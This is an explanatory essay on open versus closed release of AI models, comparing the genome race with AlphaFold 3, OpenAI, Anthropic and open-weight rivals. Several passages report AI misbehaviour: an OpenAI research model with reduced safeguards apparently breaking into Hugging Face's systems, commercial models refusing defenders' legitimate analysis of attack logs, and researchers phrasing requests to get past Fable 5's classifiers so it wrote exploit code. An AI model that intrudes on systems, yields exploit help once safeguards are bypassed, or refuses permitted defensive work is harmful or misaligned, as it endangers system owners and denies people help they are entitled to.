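Hill and Stein measured the effect on other scientists by using the fact that the predictions were news for some proteins and not for others. Of about 570,000 well-studied proteins, laboratories had already solved 8%, and for those a prediction added little. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that merely reported a structure. Their equation for the expected number of papers on a protein in year *t* is

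papers = exp(α + λ × unsolved + τ(t) + κ(t) × unsolved)

Here "unsolved" is 1 for proteins without an experimental structure before July 2021 and 0 for the rest. The term τ(t) captures changes that affected all proteins in that year, and κ(t) measures how much faster research on unsolved proteins had grown since 2020 than research on solved ones. The equation uses proportional changes because solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones.

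Before the release, κ stayed close to zero, meaning that research on unsolved and solved proteins grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how papers covering several proteins are counted. By 2024 the rise was 35 to 40%. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, so some other event in 2021 is unlikely to have caused the rise. As with the study of Celera's genes, though, the comparison cannot separate new research from research that scientists moved from solved to unsolved proteins.

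Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. A likely reason they found no rise is that a protein's shape is of little use to a drug developer who does not yet know what the protein does in a disease.

Studies of laboratory work disagree more. Hill and Stein saw no change in the total number of experimental structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their length AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently. Deposits in the archive rose by 41% for proteins predicted confidently along their full length. Follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and new kinds of fold became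 rarer. Both results can be true if laboratories moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, which would raise the second study's figure without raising the total. Mohnen and Gans worry that this will leave later models with less varied data to learn from.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, are more optimistic. They found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49% more experimental structures, including more unusual ones. Google DeepMind (2025) cites this as an independent analysis, but it supported the work, as Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges. The bigger problem is that scientists chose whether to use the tool. The study matched them on their earlier careers, but those who adopted it may have been about to do more, or more adventurous, work anyway. Mohnen and Gans largely avoid this problem by comparing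 proteins instead of people, so their finding on new folds is more convincing.

These studies measure what happened when scientists got free predictions where they had none, and the database alone could account for most of that. None of them compares an open model with a closed one. Williams's study of Celera is better evidence on access terms because it compares genes under two sets of them. The main evidence that AlphaFold 2's weights mattered as well as the database is what outsiders did by altering the model's inputs.

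### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

AlphaFold 3, published on 8 May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. In a test on 428 proteins with a small molecule attached, it placed the molecules far more accurately than the standard software, even though that software had been given the proteins' solved structures.

This made the model commercially valuable to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, founded in 2021 within Alphabet, Google's parent company. Isomorphic staff co-wrote the paper, and the company was already using the model to look for drugs.

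The model's paper came with pseudocode, a written description of the steps that a computer cannot run, instead of code. Outsiders got a free website for non-commercial use, which accepted only certain small molecules, so they could not test their own candidate drugs. The website also limited use, as Celera's had. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* reports a limit of 30 predictions a day in 2025.

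Ten scientists protested in a letter to *Nature*, which had published the paper despite its own policy on sharing code. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes their complaint that turning the pseudocode into a working program would "require months of effort". More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May. DeepMind had already promised on social media to release the model for academic use within six months. An essay in Undark pointed out that a post on X did not bind the company.

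*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that the restrictions were for biosecurity, but ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind never explicitly said so. The company said it was balancing research access against commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The commercial reason better explains why the website blocked potential drugs, since those were Isomorphic's business.

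DeepMind narrowly kept its promise by releasing the code on 11 November 2024. Tom (2024) announced the release on a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, and added that users had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. The release included the code for running the model but not for training it, and commercial use remained forbidden. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports a check of the terms in November 2026 and lists November 2024 as the date of their last revision. The protest therefore got academics access to the model after six months but gained nothing for companies.

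### How fast others copied it

Mohammed AlQuraishi's group had already made OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that outsiders could retrain. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the group began reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode within weeks. Others finished sooner, and two similar models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, appeared before the end of 2024, less than eight months after the paper.

The early copies were much worse at some tasks. One of the hardest is predicting how an antibody binds to its target, which matters for designing antibody drugs. Isomorphic Labs tested several models on 334 antibody-target pairs and counted the high-quality predictions. Its own newer system produced 2.3 times as many as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. AlphaFold 3 therefore produced about 8.6 times as many as Boltz-2 (19.8/2.3), a year or so after the first copies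 came out.

The gap closed in 2026. Elton and Estep report in *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) that Protenix-v1, released that February under a licence that allows commercial use, beat AlphaFold 3 under the same limits. In July the company Aureka released OpenDDE. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compares it with earlier open models on 164 recently solved antibody structures.

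| Open model | Released | Acceptable or better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 2024 | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | 2024 | 25.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | February 2026 | 50.0% |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | 51.0% |
| OpenDDE | July 2026 | 66.4% |

OpenFold3, from AlQuraishi's group, scored 21.9%. The improvement came partly from scale, since Aureka used 400 graphics processors for most of OpenDDE's training. It also came from free data, including AlphaFold 2's published predictions, so DeepMind helped its competitors match its next model by releasing AlphaFold 2 openly.

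Public laboratories are adding data too. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released a fully open model and 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

### The closed successor

Isomorphic announced its newer system, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026. It is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the small molecules and proteins least like those in the training data, and it also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind. Outsiders cannot download it, and it has no public website like AlphaFold 3's. OpenDDE narrowed IsoDDE's lead on antibodies within five months.

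Investors have funded this lead heavily. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company's announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026), describes good laboratory results but no drug in clinical trials yet. Isomorphic may need a closed model to raise that much money. Drugs that reach patients would be a public benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of the restrictions, but nobody can measure that benefit yet.

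### The delay compared with Celera's

Scientists had to wait for an unrestricted substitute in both cases. For AlphaFold 3, the wait was shorter if a rough copy was good enough.

| | Celera's genome | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted version appears | February 2001 | May 2024 |
| Academic use | Free, with a download limit | Free, with a daily limit; weights on application after six months |
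| Commercial use | By negotiated licence | Forbidden |
| First open substitute | 2002, for 1,047 of its 1,682 genes | By the end of 2024 |
| Open substitute of equal quality | 2003, for the last 635 genes | February 2026 |

A biologist who needed only a rough prediction waited less than eight months, but one who needed AlphaFold 3's accuracy without accepting its terms waited 21 months, nearly as long as the two years that Celera held its last genes. Academics with no commercial plans had the weights after six months. Small drug companies were worse off than Celera's customers, who could buy a licence.

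Other teams could copy AlphaFold 3 this quickly because the training data were public and DeepMind had published its method. In disclosing the method, the AlphaFold 3 paper worked rather like a gene patent. But several teams spent money and computing time rebuilding a model that already existed, though some went on to improve on it.

Williams measured how much research was lost on Celera's genes, but nobody has yet done the same for the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. The loss may be harder to limit this time, because Celera's advantage ended once the public centres had finished the genome, while a structure predictor can always be improved. For example, Protenix-v1 overtook AlphaFold 3 in the same month that Isomorphic announced IsoDDE.

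## How mission-driven AI developers have chosen between open and closed

OpenAI and Anthropic make the general-purpose models GPT and Claude. With each new model, they face the choice DeepMind faced over AlphaFold. Both companies are mission-driven. OpenAI states in its charter that its first duty is to humanity, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Both have kept their strongest models closed, usually giving safety as a reason, although closing a model also protects the income from it.

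### Five ways to release a model

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Anything | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations | Watch use, withdraw access | Claude Mythos 5 |
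| Public interface | Almost anyone who accepts the terms | Block requests, close accounts, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing to copies already downloaded | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b |
| Weights, training data and code | Anyone, who can also check or repeat the training | Nothing to copies already downloaded | Switzerland's Apertus |

Some developers start near the top of this table and move down as they learn how people use a model, an approach they call staged release. They cannot move back up once they have released the weights openly.

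Very few developers take the last option. Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open software, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so people who download these models cannot see what the developer trained them on.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). In the copy now on its website, it hopes that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original wording included the condition "as is possible safely". That phrase appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reposted the statement on the day it came out, and is also quoted in MIT Technology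 Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

Within weeks of starting OpenAI, its founders were discussing how long to stay open. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article whose author feared that publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous, with enough computers, to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his view, the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange when Musk sued it for abandoning its mission. OpenAI had nothing to sell yet, and CMSWire quotes the end of the sentence about not sharing the science, where Sutskever called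 sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders worked out that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. They agreed that only a for-profit company could raise that much, and in March 2019 OpenAI set one up within the nonprofit that capped investors' profits.

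In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future and gave "safety and security concerns" as the only reason. It also said it would need substantial resources, but did not connect this to publishing less.

OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, after training GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was keeping the full model back because people might use it maliciously. It released a version 8% of the size, then larger ones over the following months, while research partners studied the full model, as MIT Technology Review reported. It released the full model after nine months.

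OpenAI and its partners learned a good deal from delaying the full GPT-2 model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size, so releasing the full model added little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse of the released versions. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had already rebuilt the model, so the delay did less to keep it from determined people.

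The next model, GPT-3, stayed closed. From June 2020, developers could buy access through a programming interface, OpenAI's first product. OpenAI gave three main reasons for not releasing the model itself. The first was that sales would help pay for its research. Another was safety, and OpenAI later told a US government agency that it could adjust or cut off access through the interface if a use turned out to be harmful. A few weeks before the launch, Microsoft had announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, according to TechTalks.

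By March 2023 OpenAI was also withholding the method. Its 98-page report on GPT-4 left out the training data and the model's architecture, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever told Fortune that competition was the main reason. In another interview that week, also quoted by Fortune, he said of OpenAI's early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful that publishing it would make no sense, and thought everyone would see this within a few years. So he was defending a mainly commercial decision with a safety argument that he expected to grow stronger.

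OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, and Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks had told Fortune (2025) that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or send their data through its interface.

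Those models do not threaten the ones OpenAI sells. In December 2026, on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost 13 cents from gpt-oss-20b and $10 from GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, a closed model from November (overfeed.news, *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses*, 2026). Customers pay 77 times as much for the closed model because it can do more.

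| OpenAI's choice | Reason it gave | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: publish research, share patents | AI should benefit everyone | Attracting researchers |
| 2019: hold back GPT-2 | Malicious use | Little, since it had no product |
| 2020: sell access to GPT-3 | Paying for research, stopping misuse | Fees, and a return for investors |
| 2023: withhold GPT-4's method | Competition and safety | Making it harder to copy |
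| 2025: release gpt-oss | Wrong side of history on open source | Customers whom its interface could not reach |

GPT-2 is the best evidence that safety concerns alone could lead a developer to keep a model closed, since OpenAI gave up attention and goodwill by withholding a model it was not selling. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with teaching the company to release models gradually (Altman, 2026). He also wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", by which he means access to OpenAI's products. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* reads the document as cover for business decisions already made, and points out that the last principle reserves the right to change course.

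Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI rewrote its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI replied that the wording had changed to serve the same goal, and it still writes about safety elsewhere. But anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its stated mission has to ask which version applies.

### Anthropic and vetted access

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has not released the weights of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this is because developers cannot easily put safeguards on open weights or monitor their use, and can never withdraw them. Anthropic also has a clear commercial reason to keep its weights closed. Business customers pay premium prices for Claude, investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the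 public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at coding and hacking, only to a selected group of companies, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*. These companies, its partners in Project Glasswing, were to use the model to defend computer systems. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and to everyone as Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

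The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each request and the model's answer and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so if a user gets around them, the model will most likely do something harmless that it would otherwise have refused. Customers complained about the refusals, so Anthropic was accepting a commercial cost for safety.

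The restriction on Mythos probably cost Anthropic sales too, but it gives some of the largest technology companies first access to the strongest model, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the Glasswing partners. Vetting had the same weakness in biology, where experts worried that it favoured scientists at well-known universities.

OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest of those abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discussed this alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, which required them to persuade investors that business was growing and governments that the models were safe.

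### The government order against Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. It could not reliably check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

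The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere despite the order, but the evidence comes from the company that wanted the order lifted.

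Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious ways of bypassing the safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

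Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but wanted officials to use it through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if the same standard were applied to every developer, recalling models over one narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry. The government could enforce its order within hours because a single company controlled every copy of the model. It could not have recalled an open-weight model this way, whether or not its concern was justified.

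### Kimi K3 and the four-month gap

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. On a combined index of test scores, Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of its price. K3 almost matched the leading closed models at some computer tasks but not at professional work. On one test of that work it trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use to rate each other. The scale turns a rating gap into an expected share of wins:

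1/(1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

Graders comparing the two models' work would therefore prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla got 4.4 months by another method, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task an AI model can complete half the time. (METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.) Among closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a model that is 4.4 months behind can manage tasks shorter by a factor of

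2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle 12 hours of work, the best open one can handle about 7.

Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, since they are 0.8 doublings behind and gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 a month. The gap is unlikely to close so smoothly, because it widens and narrows with each round of releases. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places on the index and open models the next four. By mid-October, closed models held the top eight, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

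The measured four-month gap also covers only the closed models that companies have chosen to sell. These companies may have much stronger models in their own laboratories.

Some of the open models' progress may come from closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This takes far less computing than training from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. If Anthropic is right, its terms of use have not stopped open developers from copying a closed model, whereas in the genome race the closed side used the open side's data.

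The cheaper models have attracted users. In August 2026 a DeepSeek model became the first open model to lead OpenRouter in requests, after Google had held first place for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Most large firms buy directly from developers, so OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate how far open models have spread.

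### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The arrival of Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, and by 2 August there were 235. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* credits the letter to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft guided it.

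The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition, let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it has released them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They also argue that outsiders can find and repair faults in open models, while a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside can detect.

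The argument also suits the signatories' businesses. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the signatories asked the government to provide computing power for researchers and shared training resources, and to avoid premature restrictions, but did not promise to release anything themselves. The section on distillation defends the technique in general but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, which suits OpenAI's interest as a seller of closed models. OpenAI also had open-weight models that restrictions might have affected.

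Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI for weapons and repression. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent this, because such a government could train its model in secret. It would not stop criminals either, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

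He proposed three other measures and said that Anthropic had long supported them.

| Measure | Amodei's reason | Effect on Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China | China cannot build stronger models than the US without them | Slows its main low-price rivals |
| Stop industrial-scale distillation | It lets Chinese developers get round the chip shortage | Protects what Claude has learned |
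| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions | Adds costs for it and for its rivals |

Amodei concedes that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, but says that protecting them was never his goal. The first two measures would also give them some protection, because most of the popular open models are Chinese and depend on chips and, by his account, on distillation. This does not make his reasons insincere, and he had made the same case six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed. But nobody can separate his motives from the policy alone, because the safety and commercial arguments both support it.

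The third measure is a better test of his sincerity, since Anthropic would have to meet it too. Its effect would depend on how testers treat a model that fails. A closed developer can add classifiers and try again, while an open one must build protections into the weights, where users can remove them. Amodei says tests should decide whether open models are riskier, and mentions research by Anthropic and a partner on making open models safer.

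He disagrees with the signatories most sharply on whether wide access helps defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker might soon use a capable model to make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The signatories' examples come from software, where a defender can often repair a fault in days.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, pointed out that Anthropic had used the letter's argument in its own defense in June. The two cases are only partly alike. Anthropic had argued that blocking Fable 5 achieved little because other models could do the same things. That is also a good argument for leaving most open models alone, which Amodei accepts, but it doesn't apply to a model with a dangerous ability that no other model has.

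The government decided against a ban, according to Mozilla. The argument continued in late September, when Anthropic warned in a report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

The two American companies agreed more about the race itself. On 28 July Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a petition by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

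### Models built as public goods

Switzerland's national model, Apertus, is the closest of these cases to the public genome project. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the training data and the code. The consortium has no investors to repay and no access fees to protect, so it faces little of the conflict between mission and income seen in the other cases. Apertus also offers different benefits from a free commercial model, because outsiders can check what it learned from, retrain it with changes, and keep using it whatever happens to its makers.

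But it is much weaker than the leading models. The public genome project could match Celera on a budget of about $200 million a year. OpenAI's leaders concluded by 2017 that they needed billions a year, and no government has yet funded an open model on that scale.

Other public-interest developers have chosen not to be fully open. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract commercial developers. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. The broadcaster restricts the data because the speakers have a claim on their recordings, not for commercial reasons. Alice Popejoy similarly wanted DNA donors to have a say in how others used their genomes.

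### Publishing the result but not the tool

A developer can also publish what a model has found and keep the model closed. With AlphaFold 3, DeepMind published the method as well. Anthropic was about as open in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could explain both in detail while limiting the model to selected partners.

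Other cryptographers could check the work without the model. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK was easy to verify, because anyone could run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

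On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not say which algorithms were affected, how they had found the flaws or exactly when.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results | Model, training data, architecture |
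| HAWK and AES, July 2026 | Both attacks | Model |
| Internet cryptography, December 2026 | That the weaknesses exist, and that the newer US standards are unaffected | Model, algorithms, methods, dates |

Their stated reason is that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They had reported the flaws to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. Organisations can already avoid the flaws, without knowing their details, by switching to newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

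Commercial interest does not explain the secrecy well. The announcement also advertised what the companies' unreleased models could do, at a time when both were courting investors, but a full account would have impressed investors more. Safety seems a sufficient reason, as it was for GPT-2, and the danger is far better established than it was then. Because of the secrecy, the public cannot check the claim and has to rely on the two companies and the governments that know the details.

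## Whether the genome evidence carries over to AI release decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their cryptographic findings secret because nobody else had the models that produced them. Some writers want governments to build a public rival to such companies, and they cite the Human Genome Project as proof that this can work. Their argument assumes that a company's access terms slow later research, that an open rival can keep the harm small, that publishing does little damage, and that a developer's public mission will hold when it becomes expensive. The genome race supports all four assumptions to some degree. AI differs from the genome on each of them, though not always in a way that favours closed models.

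### Writers who draw the comparison

Martin Goodson, a data scientist who runs an AI start-up, addressed the European Commission in October 2023. In the text of his talk, *An AI for humanity* (Goodson, 2023), he likens OpenAI to Celera, as a company that began by sharing openly and then closed. He wants governments to fund an international project to build open models better than the commercial ones. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Coral (2024) asks Congress to pay for an open public language model. She also wants governments and companies to agree on rules for such models at a conference like the one in Bermuda.

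Both get parts of the history wrong.

| Claim | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The public project adopted daily release to stop Celera | Goodson | Its scientists adopted the rule 27 months before Celera existed |
| The project settled its ethical issues "without drama" | Goodson | Its ethics policy group resigned, and it broke with its own plan to limit each donor's share |
| Governments agreed to the Bermuda rules | Coral | Scientists voted by show of hands, and two funders enforced the result |
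| Celera ran a complementary programme | Coral | Celera was a rival that used the public data |
| The project brought about the US health privacy law of 1996 | Coral | Congress passed the law mainly to help workers keep their insurance when they changed jobs |
| The project returned $141 for every dollar | Coral | The figure counts the sales of the whole genomics industry |

The 1996 law has some connection with genetics, because it stopped group health plans from treating genetic information alone as an existing illness. But the health department didn't write the law's privacy rules until 2000, and Congress didn't pass the law against genetic discrimination until 2008.

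Two of the mistakes affect the advice. When Celera appeared, the public project had eight years of work behind it and a sharing rule already in force, whereas a public AI project would start years behind companies that already outspend it. A conference of governments and AI companies would also have no funder that could enforce its rules the way the two funders enforced the Bermuda rules.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His genetics case is the voluntary pause in the 1970s on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, not the genome race. The pause ended with safety guidelines agreed at Asilomar in California in 1975. He thinks it held because a small group of researchers agreed on a narrow set of technical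 risks, and AI researchers have no such agreement. He also writes that the technique, unlike AI, had no military use, because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. But the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended Asilomar, was secretly using the technique to develop such weapons in those years, so the scientists' agreement did not bind their government.

The academic case for public AI depends less on history. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, mention the genome project only as an example of governments bringing many contractors together. They want public bodies to fund, run and govern AI models, partly because officials who have built a model will regulate other models better.

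### Whether a paid interface restricts research as Celera's contracts did

Celera's terms cut later research on its genes by 20 to 30%, by Williams's estimate. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of those genes had to negotiate a licence, often after paying for the research. In contrast, a company that builds a product on a paid AI interface can look up the price, accepts much the same terms as everyone else, and owes the developer no share of its profits. The main restriction is on work that competes with the developer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop rival models.

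Scientists who study the models themselves have less access than Celera's users had. Anyone who signed Celera's agreement could look at every base, but an interface returns only a model's answers, and some research on how the model arrives at them needs its weights and internal calculations. Tan and colleagues add that a company can monitor outside auditors and cut off their access, and that the auditors often cannot tell whether they are testing the version customers use.

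An AI model offered through an interface can also refuse a request, which a DNA database never did. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the case, since Hugging Face did not name the providers and nobody has compared the models on matched tasks.

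Defenders of closed models can answer that none of this requires publishing the weights. A developer could set up an emergency mode for identified security staff and give vetted researchers deeper access. Few outsiders could run the largest models anyway. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, so most university research probably depends on smaller open models, whether or not the largest are open. These are good answers to concerns about withholding the strongest models, but they are weaker on auditing, because the company would still choose who examines it.

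Nobody has repeated Williams's study for AI models. Her method requires the same thing to have been available under two sets of terms. Developers have created a few such cases by releasing models such as GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 in stages. Until someone studies them, her percentages are a poor guide to AI. They are probably too high for products built on a model's interface and too low for research on the models themselves.

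### Whether an open rival can limit the harm

Celera's restrictions set research on the whole genome back by only about a month and a half, because the public centres sequenced the same genes within two years. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so people who avoid closed models now wait less time for a new ability than researchers waited for Celera's genes to become free.

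But unlike Celera, a closed AI developer can renew its lead with each new model. Most of the developers following with open models are also companies, and they can stop releasing them. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Meta, whose Llama models were for years the best-known open ones, will not release another after Llama 4. Any one departure matters less while the remaining companies compete, and nobody can take back the models already released.

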